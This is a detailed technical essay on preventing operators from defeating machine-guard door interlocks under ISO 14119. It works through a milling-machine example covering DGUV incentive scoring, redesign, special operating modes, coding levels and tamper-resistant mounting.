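Chip removal is more of a nuisance. The cutter is milling a deep pocket that fills with chips, and the operator opens the door 30 times a shift to clear them. He loses 40 seconds each time stopping the spindle, brushing out the chips and restarting the program. That adds up to 20 minutes, or 4.2% of an eight-hour shift. He can do the job properly with the door interlock working, so both preliminary answers are yes. Without the door, he would brush the chips away during the cut and save the 20 minutes. He gives a + for faster work and another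 for avoiding interruptions, so the incentive to defeat the interlock is present.

DGUV attaches no figures to the marks, so it is unclear whether 4.2% is a minor or a substantial benefit. The choice doesn't affect the result, because even a single opening per shift, which takes 0.14% of the time, would be enough for "present". The calculation is still useful because the table has no column for how often a task occurs. Over 220 shifts the operator loses about 73 hours, which a designer can compare with the price of a better way to remove chips.

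The third task is fault-finding. Some finished parts have a wavy surface, and the operator wants to see where in the cut the tool starts to vibrate. With the door closed, coolant covers the window and the workpiece hides the tool. In setup mode he can see the tool, but it doesn't vibrate at the low speed. He has to watch the cut at working speed with the door open, which neither mode allows. Because the task is impossible without defeating the interlock, the incentive is high, and the designer doesn't need to rate the benefit of a better view.

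| Task | Mode | Permissible in this mode? | Possible without defeat? | Benefits marked | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic machining | automatic | yes | yes | none | low |
| Chip removal | automatic | yes | yes | faster +, fewer interruptions + | present |
| Fault-finding while watching the cut | setup | yes | no | not rated | high |

The overall result for the door interlock is a high incentive to defeat it. DGUV reads European law as barring the manufacturer from putting the CE mark on this machine until it has changed the design.

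The interlock may still be defeated during automatic machining, despite the low result for that task, because the operator may have left a spare tongue in the switch after finding a fault. This may partly explain why the 2006 study, as Haghighi and colleagues recount, found a surprising number of defeats in automatic mode.

### Who should fill in the table, and when

DGUV wants the answers to come from people who are familiar with operating the machine. This is difficult for a designer, because the best time to remove an incentive is before the machine exists, when nobody is familiar with it yet. Operators of an earlier model are probably the best available substitute. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for manufacturers, recommends bringing in the companies that will use the machine, and their operators, once the protective concept is ready. Its checklist also covers whether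 manufacturers run random tests on earlier models, for usability, susceptibility to faults and defeat, and use the results in new designs.

A buyer has more to lose than the manufacturer from a bad result. In its 2011 text, DGUV points out that the buyer may be committing to the machine for 20 or 30 years, whereas the manufacturer has largely finished with it once the customer accepts it. DGUV urges buyers to carry out the assessment before every purchase, together with the people who will operate the machine. If the incentive is present or high, the buyer should look for a solution with the manufacturer and a safety specialist, or not buy. The CE mark is no substitute for this check, since half of the defeated machines in the 2006 study carried it, according to the same text (DGUV had suggested a larger share in its press release on that study).

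A company can also assess a machine that is already in use. DGUV then expects it to find the causes together with its safety specialist and to look for changes to the machine or to the way people work with it. If neither is possible, the 2011 text describes organisational measures as better than nothing. The technical rule TRBS 1151, which belongs to Germany's ordinance on the safe use of work equipment, describes the same procedure as the standard.

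IFA offers the table as an Excel sheet for one safeguard and as a web application called MaSeM, an abbreviation of the German for "incentive to defeat protective devices on machines". The user enters the machine's operating modes and safeguards, then all the tasks people perform in the area each safeguard protects, and then the benefits of defeating the safeguard for each task. According to DGUV's *MaSeM*, the program calculates the incentive from these entries.

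MaSeM improves on the spreadsheet by letting a user create a machine with several safeguards and export a report containing all the stored data. If the milling machine had a second door at the back for maintenance, the designer could score both doors under one machine, with different tasks for each. The report would show a buyer or inspector which tasks the manufacturer had considered. MaSeM runs on phones, tablets and PCs, works offline after registration, and is free as a stand-alone application. IFA accepts no liability for the content, and the program cannot check whether the entries are true.

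### How an assessment goes wrong

Leaving out a task is probably the most damaging mistake, because nothing in the table shows that it is missing. If the designer of the milling machine had listed only automatic machining, the incentive would have been low and the procedure would have ended at the second step. The machine would have kept its plain tongue switch, even though nobody can find its faults with the door closed.

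Designers tend to overlook the same kinds of tasks. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), an article in a German newsletter on occupational safety and standards, attributes much defeat to machines that lack safe ways to do commissioning, setup, adjustment or troubleshooting. A printed list of tasks does not solve this problem. Pilz's nine rows include no cleaning, maintenance or repair, even though one of the example modes is service, and repair was one of the tasks that respondents to DGUV's later survey most often associated with defeat. Some tasks are also hard to foresee from a desk. British operators of computer-controlled machine tools, according to Haghighi and colleagues, defeated interlocks for jobs such as polishing, machining inside pipes and replacing a collet, the sleeve that grips a tool or workpiece.

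Under DGUV's guide for manufacturers, the future operating company should describe some of the tasks, for instance in the specification. If that information is missing or incomplete, the manufacturer still has to identify or specify the tasks. The guide also mentions the German duty to monitor products after sale, which includes looking for defeated safeguards and using the findings in later designs.

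A row can also be too broad. Tomei advises breaking each activity down into its tasks before asking about benefits. "Fault-finding" on the milling machine might include reading an alarm on the screen, freeing a jammed workpiece and watching the cut. The incentive is low for reading the alarm and high for watching the cut. If one row covers all three tasks, an assessor may well think of the alarm, the most common case, and answer that the task is possible without defeating the interlock.

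Even with a complete list, someone who has never run the machine will get some of the marks wrong. For example, a designer might enter 0 for chip removal because the drawing shows chips falling through a grating onto a conveyor, while the operator knows that they pack into the corners of the pocket. Safety practitioners who tried out a tool developed by Haghighi and colleagues told them that an assessment by practitioners alone is subjective, because practitioners don't operate the machines, and that operators make it more realistic. According to Haghighi's thesis, designers can hardly foresee the variety of working conditions in different companies, and companies often import their machines and have no chance to talk to the manufacturer before the first start-up.

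The timing of the assessment matters for the same reason. When the machine is delivered, the window in the door is clear, and an operator may see no benefit in working with the door open. After some months of flying swarf, which British operators complained about, the same operator might enter ++ for visibility. An assessment made before delivery therefore goes out of date fairly soon, and a company that relies on it should repeat it after the machine has been in use for a while.

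An assessor who wants a particular result can also bias the scoring, because the marks leave plenty of room for judgment. A high result bars the CE mark, a present one leads to more design work, and a low one lets the designer stop. In the chip-removal row, two entries of 0 instead of + would turn "present" into "low". In the fault-finding row, the designer could argue that the operator can find the fault with the door closed by changing the settings and inspecting one part after another, though this might take a day. The task would then count as possible without defeat, and "high" would become "present". This weakness is foreseeable, but no publication on the method reports how often manufacturers exploit it.

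Some precautions take little effort. An operator who will not suffer from a bad result can supply the answers, and the designer can record the operator's name and the reason for each 0. A buyer can have its own operators fill in the table without seeing the manufacturer's version, then ask about every row where the two differ. When it is unclear whether a task is possible with the door closed, it helps to write down how the operator would do it. If nobody can describe how, the task counts as not possible.

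### Has anyone tested the method?

Two tests would show how far to trust the table. In one, several people would score the same machines independently, and researchers would count how often they agreed. In the other, researchers would score a group of machines and check, perhaps a year later, which interlocks operators had defeated.

In 2020, Haghighi and colleagues found no indication that anyone had tested IFA's table or two related checklists from DGUV and Suva. DGUV's descriptions of the table, the app and MaSeM don't mention a test either. The method is part of a standard that manufacturers rely on, but thirteen years after its adoption, these sources cite no published measure of the method's reliability.

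Assessors are likely to disagree. With nine tasks and eleven benefits, one safeguard requires up to 99 marks, and a single + is enough to move the result from low to present. If an assessor had a 1% chance of entering a + by mistake in each of the 99 boxes, and these errors were independent, he would rate a machine with no incentive as "present" 63% of the time. Real errors are unlikely to follow this pattern exactly, but the rule is clearly biased towards finding an incentive. That is the safer way to err, but it makes a "present" result of little use for comparing machines. Disagreement about whether a task is possible without defeat would be more serious, because that answer decides whether the machine is fit for sale.

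The 2011 text also claims that the probability of defeat is directly proportional to the benefit. The evidence for this is thin, because the documented cases in the 2006 study all came from defeated machines and so can't show how often people leave a safeguard alone when the benefit is small. The table's result rule doesn't use the claim either, since it treats + and ++ alike. If operators defeat a safeguard with a low score, DGUV concludes that the cause does not lie in the machine's design. That may be right, but a forgotten task or a wrong mark could also give a defeated safeguard a low score, and nobody can tell these explanations apart without a test against observed defeat.

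The closest thing to a test is a study of a different tool. Haghighi and colleagues built an assessment for machines in use, inspired by the standard but with the 72 incentives from their literature review instead of eleven benefits. They first tried it on five reports of accidents that involved defeat. Then five safety practitioners from four companies in Quebec applied it to 18 machines and 37 activities. On average, the practitioners answered yes to 82% of the yes-or-no questions about the tool, such as whether it was easy to use. No two people scored the same machine independently, so the study did not measure how closely different users' scores agree.

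The study also doesn't show that the tool can predict defeat. Practitioners first recorded whether workers were already bypassing the safeguard, and the tool's four levels of probability depend on that answer. In the published results, every bypassed safeguard was therefore rated "significant" or "high", and every other one "moderate" or "low". The study found defeat in 20 of 37 activities, but this doesn't measure how common defeat is, because the practitioners chose machines and activities where they knew of defeat or thought it possible.

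In those results, practitioners at one company marked only two incentives for each of six activities on two coating machines and a winder, and workers bypassed the guards every time. One of the two incentives was that the job required removing the safeguard. At another company, practitioners marked 40 incentives to bypass a press's light curtain during preventive maintenance, including that one, but nobody bypassed it. Different people scored the two plants, and conditions in them surely differed. Still, the contrast is a reason to distrust any method that adds incentives up, and it gives some support to IFA's decision to treat tasks that people can't do with the safeguard in place as a separate class. It also shows that workers don't always defeat the safeguard for such tasks, at least where they have another safe procedure, such as locking off the machine's energy supply.

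A manufacturer could run a modest test of the scores without a research budget. DGUV's guide already recommends that manufacturers encourage service staff to notice defeated safeguards on their machines and report them to the design department. A manufacturer that has kept its MaSeM reports could compare the staff's findings with the original scores and see whether the doors with spare actuator tongues in their switches are the ones rated "high".

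## Removing the incentive by redesign and by extra operating modes

The scoring table showed a high incentive to defeat the milling machine's door interlock, so the designer tries to remove that incentive, which is the third step in ISO 14119. She can redesign the machine so that the operator no longer has to do the task, or can do it with the door closed. Otherwise she can add an operating mode in which he works with the door open and other measures protect him.

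Redesign is a better choice than an extra operating mode where it works, although Fortress Safety lists the two side by side. This is because a closed door protects the operator however he behaves, while a mode with the door open protects him only if he uses it for the right job. The EU machinery directive, *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), follows the same order. It requires manufacturers to eliminate or reduce risks by design first, then add protective measures for the remaining risks, and only then warn users.

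### Taking away the reason to open the door

The surest redesign removes the task that gives people a reason to defeat the interlock. ISO's draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard on machine design, has headings for reliable equipment, automatic loading and unloading, and setting and maintenance points outside the danger zone. ISO lists these as ways to limit exposure to hazards, but they also remove incentives to defeat interlocks, such as the need to clear a jammed feeder.

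On the milling machine, the designer adds nozzles that wash the deep pocket with coolant during the cut. A chip conveyor under the table wouldn't help, because the chips packed into the pocket never reach it. The operator now opens the door three times a shift instead of 30, to clear the corners that the jets miss. At 40 seconds each time (all the figures are still invented), he loses 2 minutes instead of 20, or 0.4% of the shift instead of 4.2%. Over 220 shifts, the nozzles save him about 66 hours.

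She could also shorten each opening. Suppose the operator spends 15 of the 40 seconds waiting for the spindle to run down, 10 brushing and 15 restarting the program. With a brake that stops the spindle in 5 seconds and a control that takes another 5 to resume the program where it left off, each opening would take 20 seconds. Thirty openings would then take 10 minutes, so the nozzles save more time. But the brake saves time whenever the operator opens the door, including for tasks the designer forgot to list. If the door has guard locking, the brake also reduces how long it must stay shut.

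Other tasks need only a better view. NHP's *Safety Systems Must Be Designed For Productivity* (2014), a supplier's blog post, gives a transparent guard as its example of a design change that removes the incentive to defeat an interlock. Lighting matters as much as a transparent guard, and the directive requires manufacturers to provide appropriate lighting for internal parts that need frequent inspection and adjustment.

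Windows wear out, though. British operators complained of scratches, and in *Versprödete Sichtfenster gefährden den Bediener*, an article from the German machine tool builders' association, Würz and Mödden (2002) warned that panes also turn brittle with age, which endangers the operator if the machine throws out a fragment. The coatings available at the time gave too little protection inside a machine tool, and tests suggested replacing the panes every two years. A designer who relies on a window to remove the incentive to defeat an interlock should therefore plan for regular replacement and make the window quick to change.

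If long bars have to stick out of the machine, the guard can have an opening that is too narrow or too deep for a hand to reach the cutter. ISO 13857 gives the distances. On very large machines it may be easier to put the guard around the operator than around the cutter. DGUV's *Fachbereich AKTUELL FBHM-132*, draft guidance on large cutting machines, describes an operator's stand with interlocked guards and panes strong enough to stop ejected parts.

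### Running the machine with the door open

Some tasks still need the door open. KANBrief notes that people defeat safeguards even on machines that have safe modes for such tasks, generally because the operator can't see enough or has to work too slowly. A mode therefore removes an incentive only if the operator can see enough to do the job in it at a tolerable pace.

The machinery directive permits a machine to run with a guard open when certain operations require it. The mode selector must then meet four conditions at the same time, which would apply to the milling machine as follows.

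1. It disables all other modes. In setup mode, nobody can start the automatic program.
2. Dangerous parts move only while the operator keeps a control pressed.
3. They move only in conditions of reduced risk, without hazards from linked sequences. The spindle turns slowly, and the tool changer doesn't swing in when it stops.
4. Nothing the operator does to a sensor, deliberately or by accident, can set off a dangerous movement. If he leans on the sensor that detects a loaded pallet, the pallet changer stays still.

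If a machine can't meet all four conditions, the selector must activate other protective measures that ensure "a safe intervention zone". The operator must also be able to control the parts he is working on from the place where he adjusts them. The industry interview *VDW Looks to Strengthen and Clarify Standards for Occupational Safety* describes a portable control for this purpose on a machining centre, a milling machine that changes its own tools.

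Two kinds of device can help meet the second condition. A hold-to-run control starts a movement when the operator presses it and stops the movement when he lets go. An enabling device only permits movement. According to DGUV's *Industrial robots*, pressing it must not by itself start a movement, so the operator needs another control to start the machine. Industrial robots built since February 2007 must have enabling switches with three positions. The robot can move only while the operator holds the switch in the middle position, so it stops if he lets go or clenches his hand in fright. A machine tool designer can use the same kind of switch.

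The selector must lock in each position, and each position must correspond to a single mode. Alternatively, the manufacturer can use another method that restricts certain functions to certain categories of operator. DGUV's *Sicherheitsbezogene Betriebsarten an spanenden Werkzeugmaschinen der Metallbearbeitung* (2021), guidance on the modes of metal-cutting machines, divides mode selection into three parts. The access system, such as a key or password, establishes who may choose a mode. The operator chooses with the selection system, and the activation system passes the choice to the safety-related control. The new mode may not be able to start until the process has ended safely. DGUV also recommends displaying any unmet condition, such as a missing key. This is useful because an operator who can't tell why setup mode won't start may well use a spare tongue to defeat the interlock.

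Only one person should be able to move the machine. The directive requires that using one control position prevent the use of any other, except to stop the machine. A colleague at the main panel therefore can't start the spindle while the operator's hands are near the cutter.

Standards for particular machines turn these rules into numbered modes. ISO 16090-1, which covers machining centres and milling machines, applies to the example machine. OPC Foundation's *MachineOperationMode*, a data-exchange specification with definitions derived from machine safety standards, assigns 0 to manual mode, 1 to automatic mode, 2 to setup mode and 3 to automatic running with manual intervention. In automatic mode the axes can move at full speed, and the operator can load a workpiece by hand only while the program is stopped. In setup mode the machine limits the speed of the axes. ISO 16090-1 also has a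 service mode.

For the tasks that most often lead to defeat, a designer of such a machine might compare these options.

| Task | Redesign to try first | Mode if the door must be open |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | a probe that finds the workpiece's position with the door closed | setup mode, low speed, enabling device |
| Tool change | a tool magazine that the operator loads from outside | setup mode, magazine moves one place at a time while he holds a control |
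| Fault-finding | clear fault messages, a camera, a vibration sensor | manual intervention, limited speed and travel, enabling device |
| Process observation | a better window, a camera, a wiper for the pane | manual intervention, or a special observation mode |

These rules will probably outlast the directive, which *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) is due to replace. *Main changes between Annex I of machinery directive 2006/42/CE and Annex III* (2023), a list that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC compiled for their committees, includes no change to mode selection. However, the list predates the regulation's final text, and its compilers warn that there may be other changes.

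The regulation also defines "substantial modification", which matters to a firm that wants to add a mode to a machine it already owns. A change that the manufacturer did not foresee, and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, can count as one if it calls for new protective devices that require altering the existing safety control system. Adding a mode that runs with the door open could easily count as a substantial modification, so it is much simpler to order the mode with the machine.

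### The process observation mode

An enabling device is a poor solution for long jobs because nobody can hold one down for an hour. DGUV's *Prozessbeobachtung in der Fertigung* (2018) notes that letting go at the wrong moment can also seriously damage the workpiece or the machine. Sometimes the speed limits in the standard's modes are too low for the work. DGUV's examples include machining a contour that the operator can't see from outside, taking off hundredths of a millimetre, and correcting the settings of a robot that builds up worn parts by welding.

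In *"Process observation" operating mode*, published by KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, two machine-safety specialists report that when a machine has no mode for a special case, firms often defeat the safeguard and make no effort to find a safe solution. In some cases they defeat it permanently because the special case keeps recurring. An additional mode is meant to prevent this by letting the operator watch the automatic process for a limited time with the door open and without holding a switch.

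The German insurers issued criteria for the observation mode in September 2009, and the idea then entered the European standards for integrated manufacturing systems, machining centres and milling machines. DGUV regards this as a result of its work on interlock defeat. Some manufacturers include the mode as standard. A sponsored article, ProcessOnline's *Worry-free access management for complex machine tool operations*, describes machining centres with five modes, where setup and manual intervention need an enabling switch but process monitoring doesn't.

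DGUV's criteria are strict. The manufacturer first asks whether the normal modes, a video camera or a sensor for vibration in the machine's structure would be enough. If not, the future user must explain convincingly why the mode is unavoidable. The two sides must discuss this in person, because DGUV does not accept a form with ticked boxes as proof. The manufacturer then assesses the added risks and restricts the mode to what the job needs, for example by:

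- limiting speeds and travel to the maximum that the process requires
- switching off every dangerous movement that the job doesn't need
- blocking automatic tool changes and pallet changes
- turning off high-pressure coolant and any open chip conveyor
- requiring a manual start after each spindle stop
- fitting a separate key switch or an equivalent selector

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the user's firm may be able to reduce it with special training, regular instruction and protective equipment. If it can't, the machine must not have the mode. The manual must record the user's reasons and the foreseeable misuse. The current edition, DGUV's *Prozessbeobachtung in der Fertigung* (2023), keeps the same approach and repeats a warning against bridging safeguards with hidden key switches.

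According to KAN, Britain's HSE held that mode 3 as a whole fails to satisfy the machinery directive, partly because it does not make full use of the available technology. When ISO 16090-1 became a European standard, the British committee voted against it and gave its reasons in the foreword to the British edition, BSI's *Machine tools safety* (2018). The committee feared that manufacturers would provide mode 3 where it was not strictly needed, since the standard did not clearly list the acceptable circumstances. It also objected that designers could leave out the enabling device for ergonomic reasons, which it thought would reduce protection even if they added other engineering controls.

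The legal dispute is about the directive's four conditions. A mode in which the operator doesn't have to hold down a control can't meet the second, so it depends on the alternative clause about a safe intervention zone. DGUV reads the directive as expressly allowing such a mode once someone has shown that it is unavoidable. It also relies on the general principle that machines need only meet the requirements as far as possible when the state of the art doesn't allow full compliance. This argument works for a few special jobs but is much weaker for a mode supplied with every machine, because nobody has shown that each buyer needs it.

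ISO later accepted the British view on one point. According to the foreword to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Machine Tools Safety* (2024), mode 3 always requires an enabling device in the 2022 edition. A designer who wants to omit the device can therefore no longer rely on mode 3 of that standard and has to justify the design from the directive. DGUV's 2023 criteria still refer to a German edition from 2019, before the change. The other complaint, about the missing list of circumstances, may also be resolved, at least for lathes. DIN's *Machine tools* records a project, begun in July 2021, for a technical report with examples of when mode 3 applies to them.

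### Scoring the milling machine again

The operator of the example machine wants to see where in the cut the tool starts to vibrate. By DGUV's criteria, the designer should first try a vibration sensor, which could be all the operator needs. Suppose the sensor shows when the vibration starts but not whether the tool, the workpiece or the clamp is moving, and the operator still has to look. That part of the cut lasts 90 seconds, so he can hold an enabling device throughout, and the designer doesn't need the disputed version of the mode.

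Her observation mode lets the spindle run at the working speed for this cut, assuming that speed is within the standard's limit for mode 3. The tool can travel only in the area around the pocket. The coolant runs at low pressure, and the tool changer and chip conveyor stay off. The operator needs a personal key to select the mode and carries the enabling device on a portable control. Because the cutter turns as fast as in production, the risk reduction has to come mostly from these restrictions and from keeping his hands well away.

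She goes through the table with him again.

| Task | Incentive before | Incentive now | Benefits he still marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic machining | low | low | none |
| Chip removal | present | present | faster + |
| Fault-finding while watching the cut | high | present | easier + |

Fault-finding is no longer rated "high" because he can now do it in a mode meant for it, without defeating the interlock. He still gives a + because using the spare tongue would save him selecting the mode and holding the switch. The result for the whole door falls from "high" to "present", which removes DGUV's objection to the CE mark.

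The chip-removal row has the same result as before, although the operator now loses only a tenth as much time, because the entry does not change unless the benefit disappears entirely. The designer could reasonably enter 0 for a loss of two minutes a shift, but it is better to keep the + and write the minutes next to it, so that a buyer can see that an incentive remains and how small it is. Because an incentive remains, the designer still has to make the switch itself harder to defeat.

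### When the special mode becomes the normal one

The operator could also select the new mode to brush out chips while the cutter turns, the kind of misuse that DGUV counts as defeat. The chip-removal row would then change from "present" to "high". A designer who adds a mode should therefore score every task again, not just the one the mode was meant for.

This is the main objection to alternative modes, and the British committee's fear that people would disable safeguards unnecessarily is a version of it. Some evidence supports it. DGUV's 2021 guidance reports that firms occasionally leave the key in the mode selector and rarely or never remove it, so anyone can choose any mode. KAN's two specialists defend the observation mode but concede that users have often been too quick to demand it and that technical alternatives have repeatedly been found. Neither source gives figures, so it is unclear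 how common either problem is.

The specialists reply that no accidents have been reported in mode 3 on machine tools. This is only limited evidence that the mode is safe, because the German insurers' statistics had no category even for defeated safeguards, and investigators may not record which mode a machine was in. The specialists also do not say how many machines have mode 3 or how often people use it. One of them, Christoph Meyer, chaired the ISO working group responsible for the standard.

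The better argument for observation mode compares it with what operators would otherwise do. An operator who defeats the interlock with a spare tongue in the switch has the whole machine running at full speed, tool changer included. In observation mode he has a restricted machine and a switch that stops it. If an hour at the open door is a fifth as dangerous in the mode as with the interlock defeated, replacing defeat with the mode for the same number of hours cuts the risk by 80%. The risk stays below the old level until people spend five times as many hours at the open door as before. That could happen on a machine where one operator used to defeat the interlock and a whole shift now uses the mode, but it is unlikely on a machine that needs the mode twice a week.

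Designers can influence how many hours people spend in observation mode. DGUV wants speed and travel limited and movements such as tool changes disabled, partly to stop firms from running machines continuously with the doors open. If the program halts at the first tool change, nobody can finish an ordinary part in this mode. A timer that returns the machine to a safe stop after a few minutes would have a similar effect. Access limits are less dependable because they rely on the firm. DGUV says personal electronic keys can curb the habit of leaving the key in the selector, but KAN considers the dependence on managers a weak point of the whole approach.

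Access limits can also be too tight. If the foreman keeps the only key in an office at the far end of the hall, an operator who needs 90 seconds at the open door will find it quicker to use the spare tongue, and the incentive to defeat the interlock returns. The operator of the example machine should have his own key, and the restrictions on the machine should be the main safeguard against his using the observation mode for production. The nozzles also reduce the incentive to misuse this mode, because they cut door openings from 30 a shift to three, and the time he could save from up to 20 minutes to no more than two.

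## Making defeat harder with coded, hidden and fixed actuators

After the redesign, the milling machine's operator would still save two minutes a shift, and avoid having to select a mode, by defeating the door interlock. The designer therefore moves to the fourth step in ISO 14119, which is to make defeat harder. Part of this work belongs to the first step, because the standard's rules on arranging and fastening a switch and its actuator apply even to an interlock that nobody has a reason to defeat.

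### Arrangement and fastening

*Group safety standard ISO14119:2013*, a guide from the switch manufacturer IDEC, lists basic rules for mounting interlock switches and their actuators. The designer must fasten both parts so that they can't work loose and nobody can loosen them without a tool, which doesn't include a coin or a nail file. Both must be placed where damage is unlikely, or be protected from it. If the actuator is mechanical and uncoded, such as a cam, the switch must also be permanently held in place after adjustment, for example with a pin or a dowel.

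The designer also may not use the switch as the door's end stop unless the switch's manufacturer allows it. She must check how far the door can open before the switch reacts. If the tongue has to come out 15 mm before the circuit opens, the spindle keeps turning while the door is open by up to 15 mm, and she must make sure nobody can reach the cutter with a finger through that gap.

The rule that maintenance staff must be able to reach the interlock to test and repair it conflicts with the additional measures, because a switch that a fitter can reach easily is usually easy for an operator to reach too. IDEC adds that the designer must still consider defeat when providing this access. Most of the cost of the additional measures comes from this conflict.

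### Types and coding levels

ISO 14119 sorts interlocks by how the switch senses the actuator and by whether the actuator is coded, meaning that the manufacturer designed it to work with a particular switch.

| Type | How the switch senses the guard | Actuator | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mechanically | uncoded | cam, turning lever, switch built into a hinge |
| 2 | mechanically | coded | shaped tongue |
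| 3 | without contact | uncoded | metal plate in front of a proximity switch |
| 4 | without contact | coded | radio (RFID) tag, coded magnet |
| 5 | through the transfer of a key | trapped key | door lock and key-operated switch |

The type numbers are not a ranking. A Type 3 switch is newer technology than a tongue switch, but IDEC points out that any metal the Type 3 switch reacts to can replace its actuator. In *Design and Selection of Interlocking Devices in Accordance with EN ISO 14119*, a white paper for the sensor maker SICK, Görnemann (2016) also warns that several of SICK's Type 3 sensors were not designed for safety applications. A designer who uses one has to take extra precautions against faults.

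A trapped-key system, the type that ISO added in 2024, consists of at least two devices that work together through a key. In a simple system, the operator turns a key on the control panel to switch off the drive and can then remove the key. The same key opens the door, and the door lock holds it until someone closes the door, so nobody can start the machine while the door is open. On a machine that people can walk into, the person entering may carry a second key, which ISO calls a personnel key. The machine can't restart until that person has come out and returned it.

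The level of coding depends on how many variations of the actuator exist.

| Coding level | Variations |
|---|---|
| Low | 1 to 9 |
| Medium | 10 to 1,000 |
| High | more than 1,000 |

The 2024 edition adds that the interlock must evaluate the different codes. Apfeld writes that manufacturers must also use the codes they have available. A design with 5,000 possible codes gives little protection if every switch is made with one of the same three.

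Coding makes it unlikely that an actuator from another door will work in this one. Suppose a workshop has 20 other actuators of the same model, and the manufacturer distributes its codes evenly and at random. If there is only one code, which still counts as low-level coding, all 20 will fit. With nine codes, the chance that at least one fits is 91%. Medium coding starts at ten codes, where the chance is 88%, and includes 1,000 codes, where it is 2%. Medium coding can therefore be hardly better than low coding or nearly as good as high coding. The device's instructions must state the level, according to Görnemann, but a designer who chooses medium coding should also ask the manufacturer for the number of codes.

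### What each additional measure prevents

Operators can defeat an interlock by putting a substitute actuator in the switch, by removing the real actuator or the switch and bringing the two together, or by bypassing the switch electrically. The additional measures differ in which of these methods they prevent.

**Mounting the switch out of reach**, for example at the top of a tall door frame, keeps people from getting to it while they are working. This works only if there is nothing nearby to stand on, such as a platform or a stack of pallets. IDEC advises checking measures of this kind where the machine is installed.

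**Shielding** puts an obstacle, such as a metal cover, between people and the switch. The real actuator can still enter when the door closes, but nobody can insert a substitute while the door is open. **Hidden mounting** places the switch inside the frame or behind the closed door, so that an operator can't see or reach it. Görnemann mentions that hidden mounting also protects the switch from chips and abrasive dust, so it can be useful on a milling machine even if nobody tries to defeat the switch.

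**Non-detachable fixing** stops people from removing the actuator or the switch. An ordinary hexagon-head screw satisfies the basic rule on fastening, since nobody can undo it with a coin. But it fails as an additional measure because the standard's definition of defeat treats hexagon keys, screwdrivers and pliers as readily available. Pilz lists welding, bonding, bolting and capping as methods of permanent attachment. A fitter usually has to destroy the fixing to replace the part.

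**Status monitoring** uses the machine's control system to check for implausible signals. In Apfeld's example, a process requires somebody to open and close a door at a certain step. If the switch doesn't report the change, somebody has probably defeated it, and the control system can prevent the next step. **Cyclic testing** suits doors that people open less predictably. The control system prompts the operator at intervals to open and close the door, and the machine keeps running only if the signal changes as it should. Both measures work against any lasting defeat, whatever the method, because the signal stays "closed" even when the door should be open. They are less useful when somebody defeats an interlock for two minutes during a cut and then restores it.

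ISO also requires periodic tests of interlock switches on doors that people seldom open, because a fault in one can go unnoticed until a second fault disables the interlock. According to Görnemann, manual tests must take place at least once a month where the interlock has to meet performance level e, the highest of the five reliability levels in ISO 13849-1. At level d with a two-channel design, once a year is enough. Programming the control system to demand this test also gives some protection against defeat at no extra cost, though a monthly test could leave a defeated interlock undiscovered for weeks.

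**A second interlock with a plausibility check** puts two switches on one door, and the control system stops the machine if their signals disagree about whether the door is open. Someone would then have to defeat both switches at the same time. The measure is stronger if the two switches work differently, such as a tongue switch and a radio-tag switch, because no single spare part can operate both. The control system also has to receive the two signals separately. Manufacturers often connect the switches of several doors in series to save on wiring, and Apfeld describes how this can hide faults. The safety relay detects a broken switch on one door, but opening and closing another door on the same line clears the fault from the relay's memory, and the machine can start.

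Electrical bypassing gets less attention than substitute actuators. DGUV's *Auswahl und Anbringung von Verriegelungseinrichtungen* (2014), a guide to selecting and mounting interlocks, does have a heading for those connected by a plug. Hiding the switch does not prevent electrical bypassing if its connector is left on the outside of the frame.

### Which measures ISO requires

Under the 2013 edition, designers must take some additional measures for each kind of interlock and can choose others from a list. Görnemann reproduces the table of these measures.

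| Interlock | Minimum additional measures, 2013 edition |
|---|---|
| Type 1 except hinge switches, and Type 3 | one of: out of reach, shielding, hidden mounting, monitoring or cyclic testing, non-detachable fixing of both switch and actuator |
| Type 1 hinge switches | non-detachable fixing of both switch and actuator |
| Types 2 and 4, low or medium coding | non-detachable fixing of the actuator, and one of: out of reach, shielding, hidden mounting, monitoring or cyclic testing |
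| Types 2 and 4, high coding | non-detachable fixing of the actuator |
| Trapped-key systems, medium or high coding | non-detachable fixing of both switch and actuator |

For some of these interlocks, ISO also recommends a second device with a plausibility check, but doesn't require it. Under a note, coded actuators can be enough in trapped-key systems if the number of devices on a site is known. The coding level must then be medium or high, and if the codes are marked on the devices, each device should have a different code.

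Pilz's 2020 poster gives the same rules for low, medium and high coding, with one exception. It marks some of Pilz's own products as needing no measures, although the table has no such exemption for coded devices. A buyer should ask Pilz why.

The first row is oddly lenient because it requires only one measure for an uncoded proximity switch, while a low-coded tongue switch needs two. The designer may choose non-detachable fixing as that one measure. Welding both parts in place would therefore satisfy the table even if the switch were in full view, where another piece of metal could still actuate it. For a Type 3 device, shielding or hiding the switch is a much better choice than fixing it. ISO presumably didn't intend the loophole, since further notes describe the measures as minimum requirements and state that the risk assessment may call for more than one.

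The 2024 edition almost certainly changed this table, but neither ISO's foreword nor *Main changes in the ISO 14119 standard for interlocking devices*, a trade-press summary, lists the changed entries. The contents list shows that trapped-key systems now have their own subclause, with rules on retaining and reproducing keys. For other interlocks, the 2013 entries are a reasonable guide to what designers will need, but anyone who declares conformity with the 2024 edition should check every entry against the new text. DGUV's guide for manufacturers, issued in English in June 2025, still refers to the old clause.

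DGUV also disagrees with one point in ISO's order of steps. Under ISO's procedure, a designer who finds no incentive to defeat the interlock can stop after the basic measures. DGUV advises that designers must make defeat harder from the start, because somebody may defeat a safeguard even when the incentive is low if doing so takes little time or material. The scoring method can miss a task or a benefit, which supports DGUV's view. The cheapest additional measures, such as riveting the actuator, therefore make sense on any door, but expensive ones are harder to justify on a door with a low score.

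### Spare actuators and keys

High coding doesn't stop an operator from unscrewing the door's own actuator and using it to defeat the switch, or from using a spare with the same code. DGUV considers position switches with separate actuators particularly susceptible to defeat for these two reasons. Apfeld reports that people defeated Type 2 switches more often than any other part in the 2006 study. This doesn't prove that they are the easiest to defeat, because he doesn't say how common each type was.

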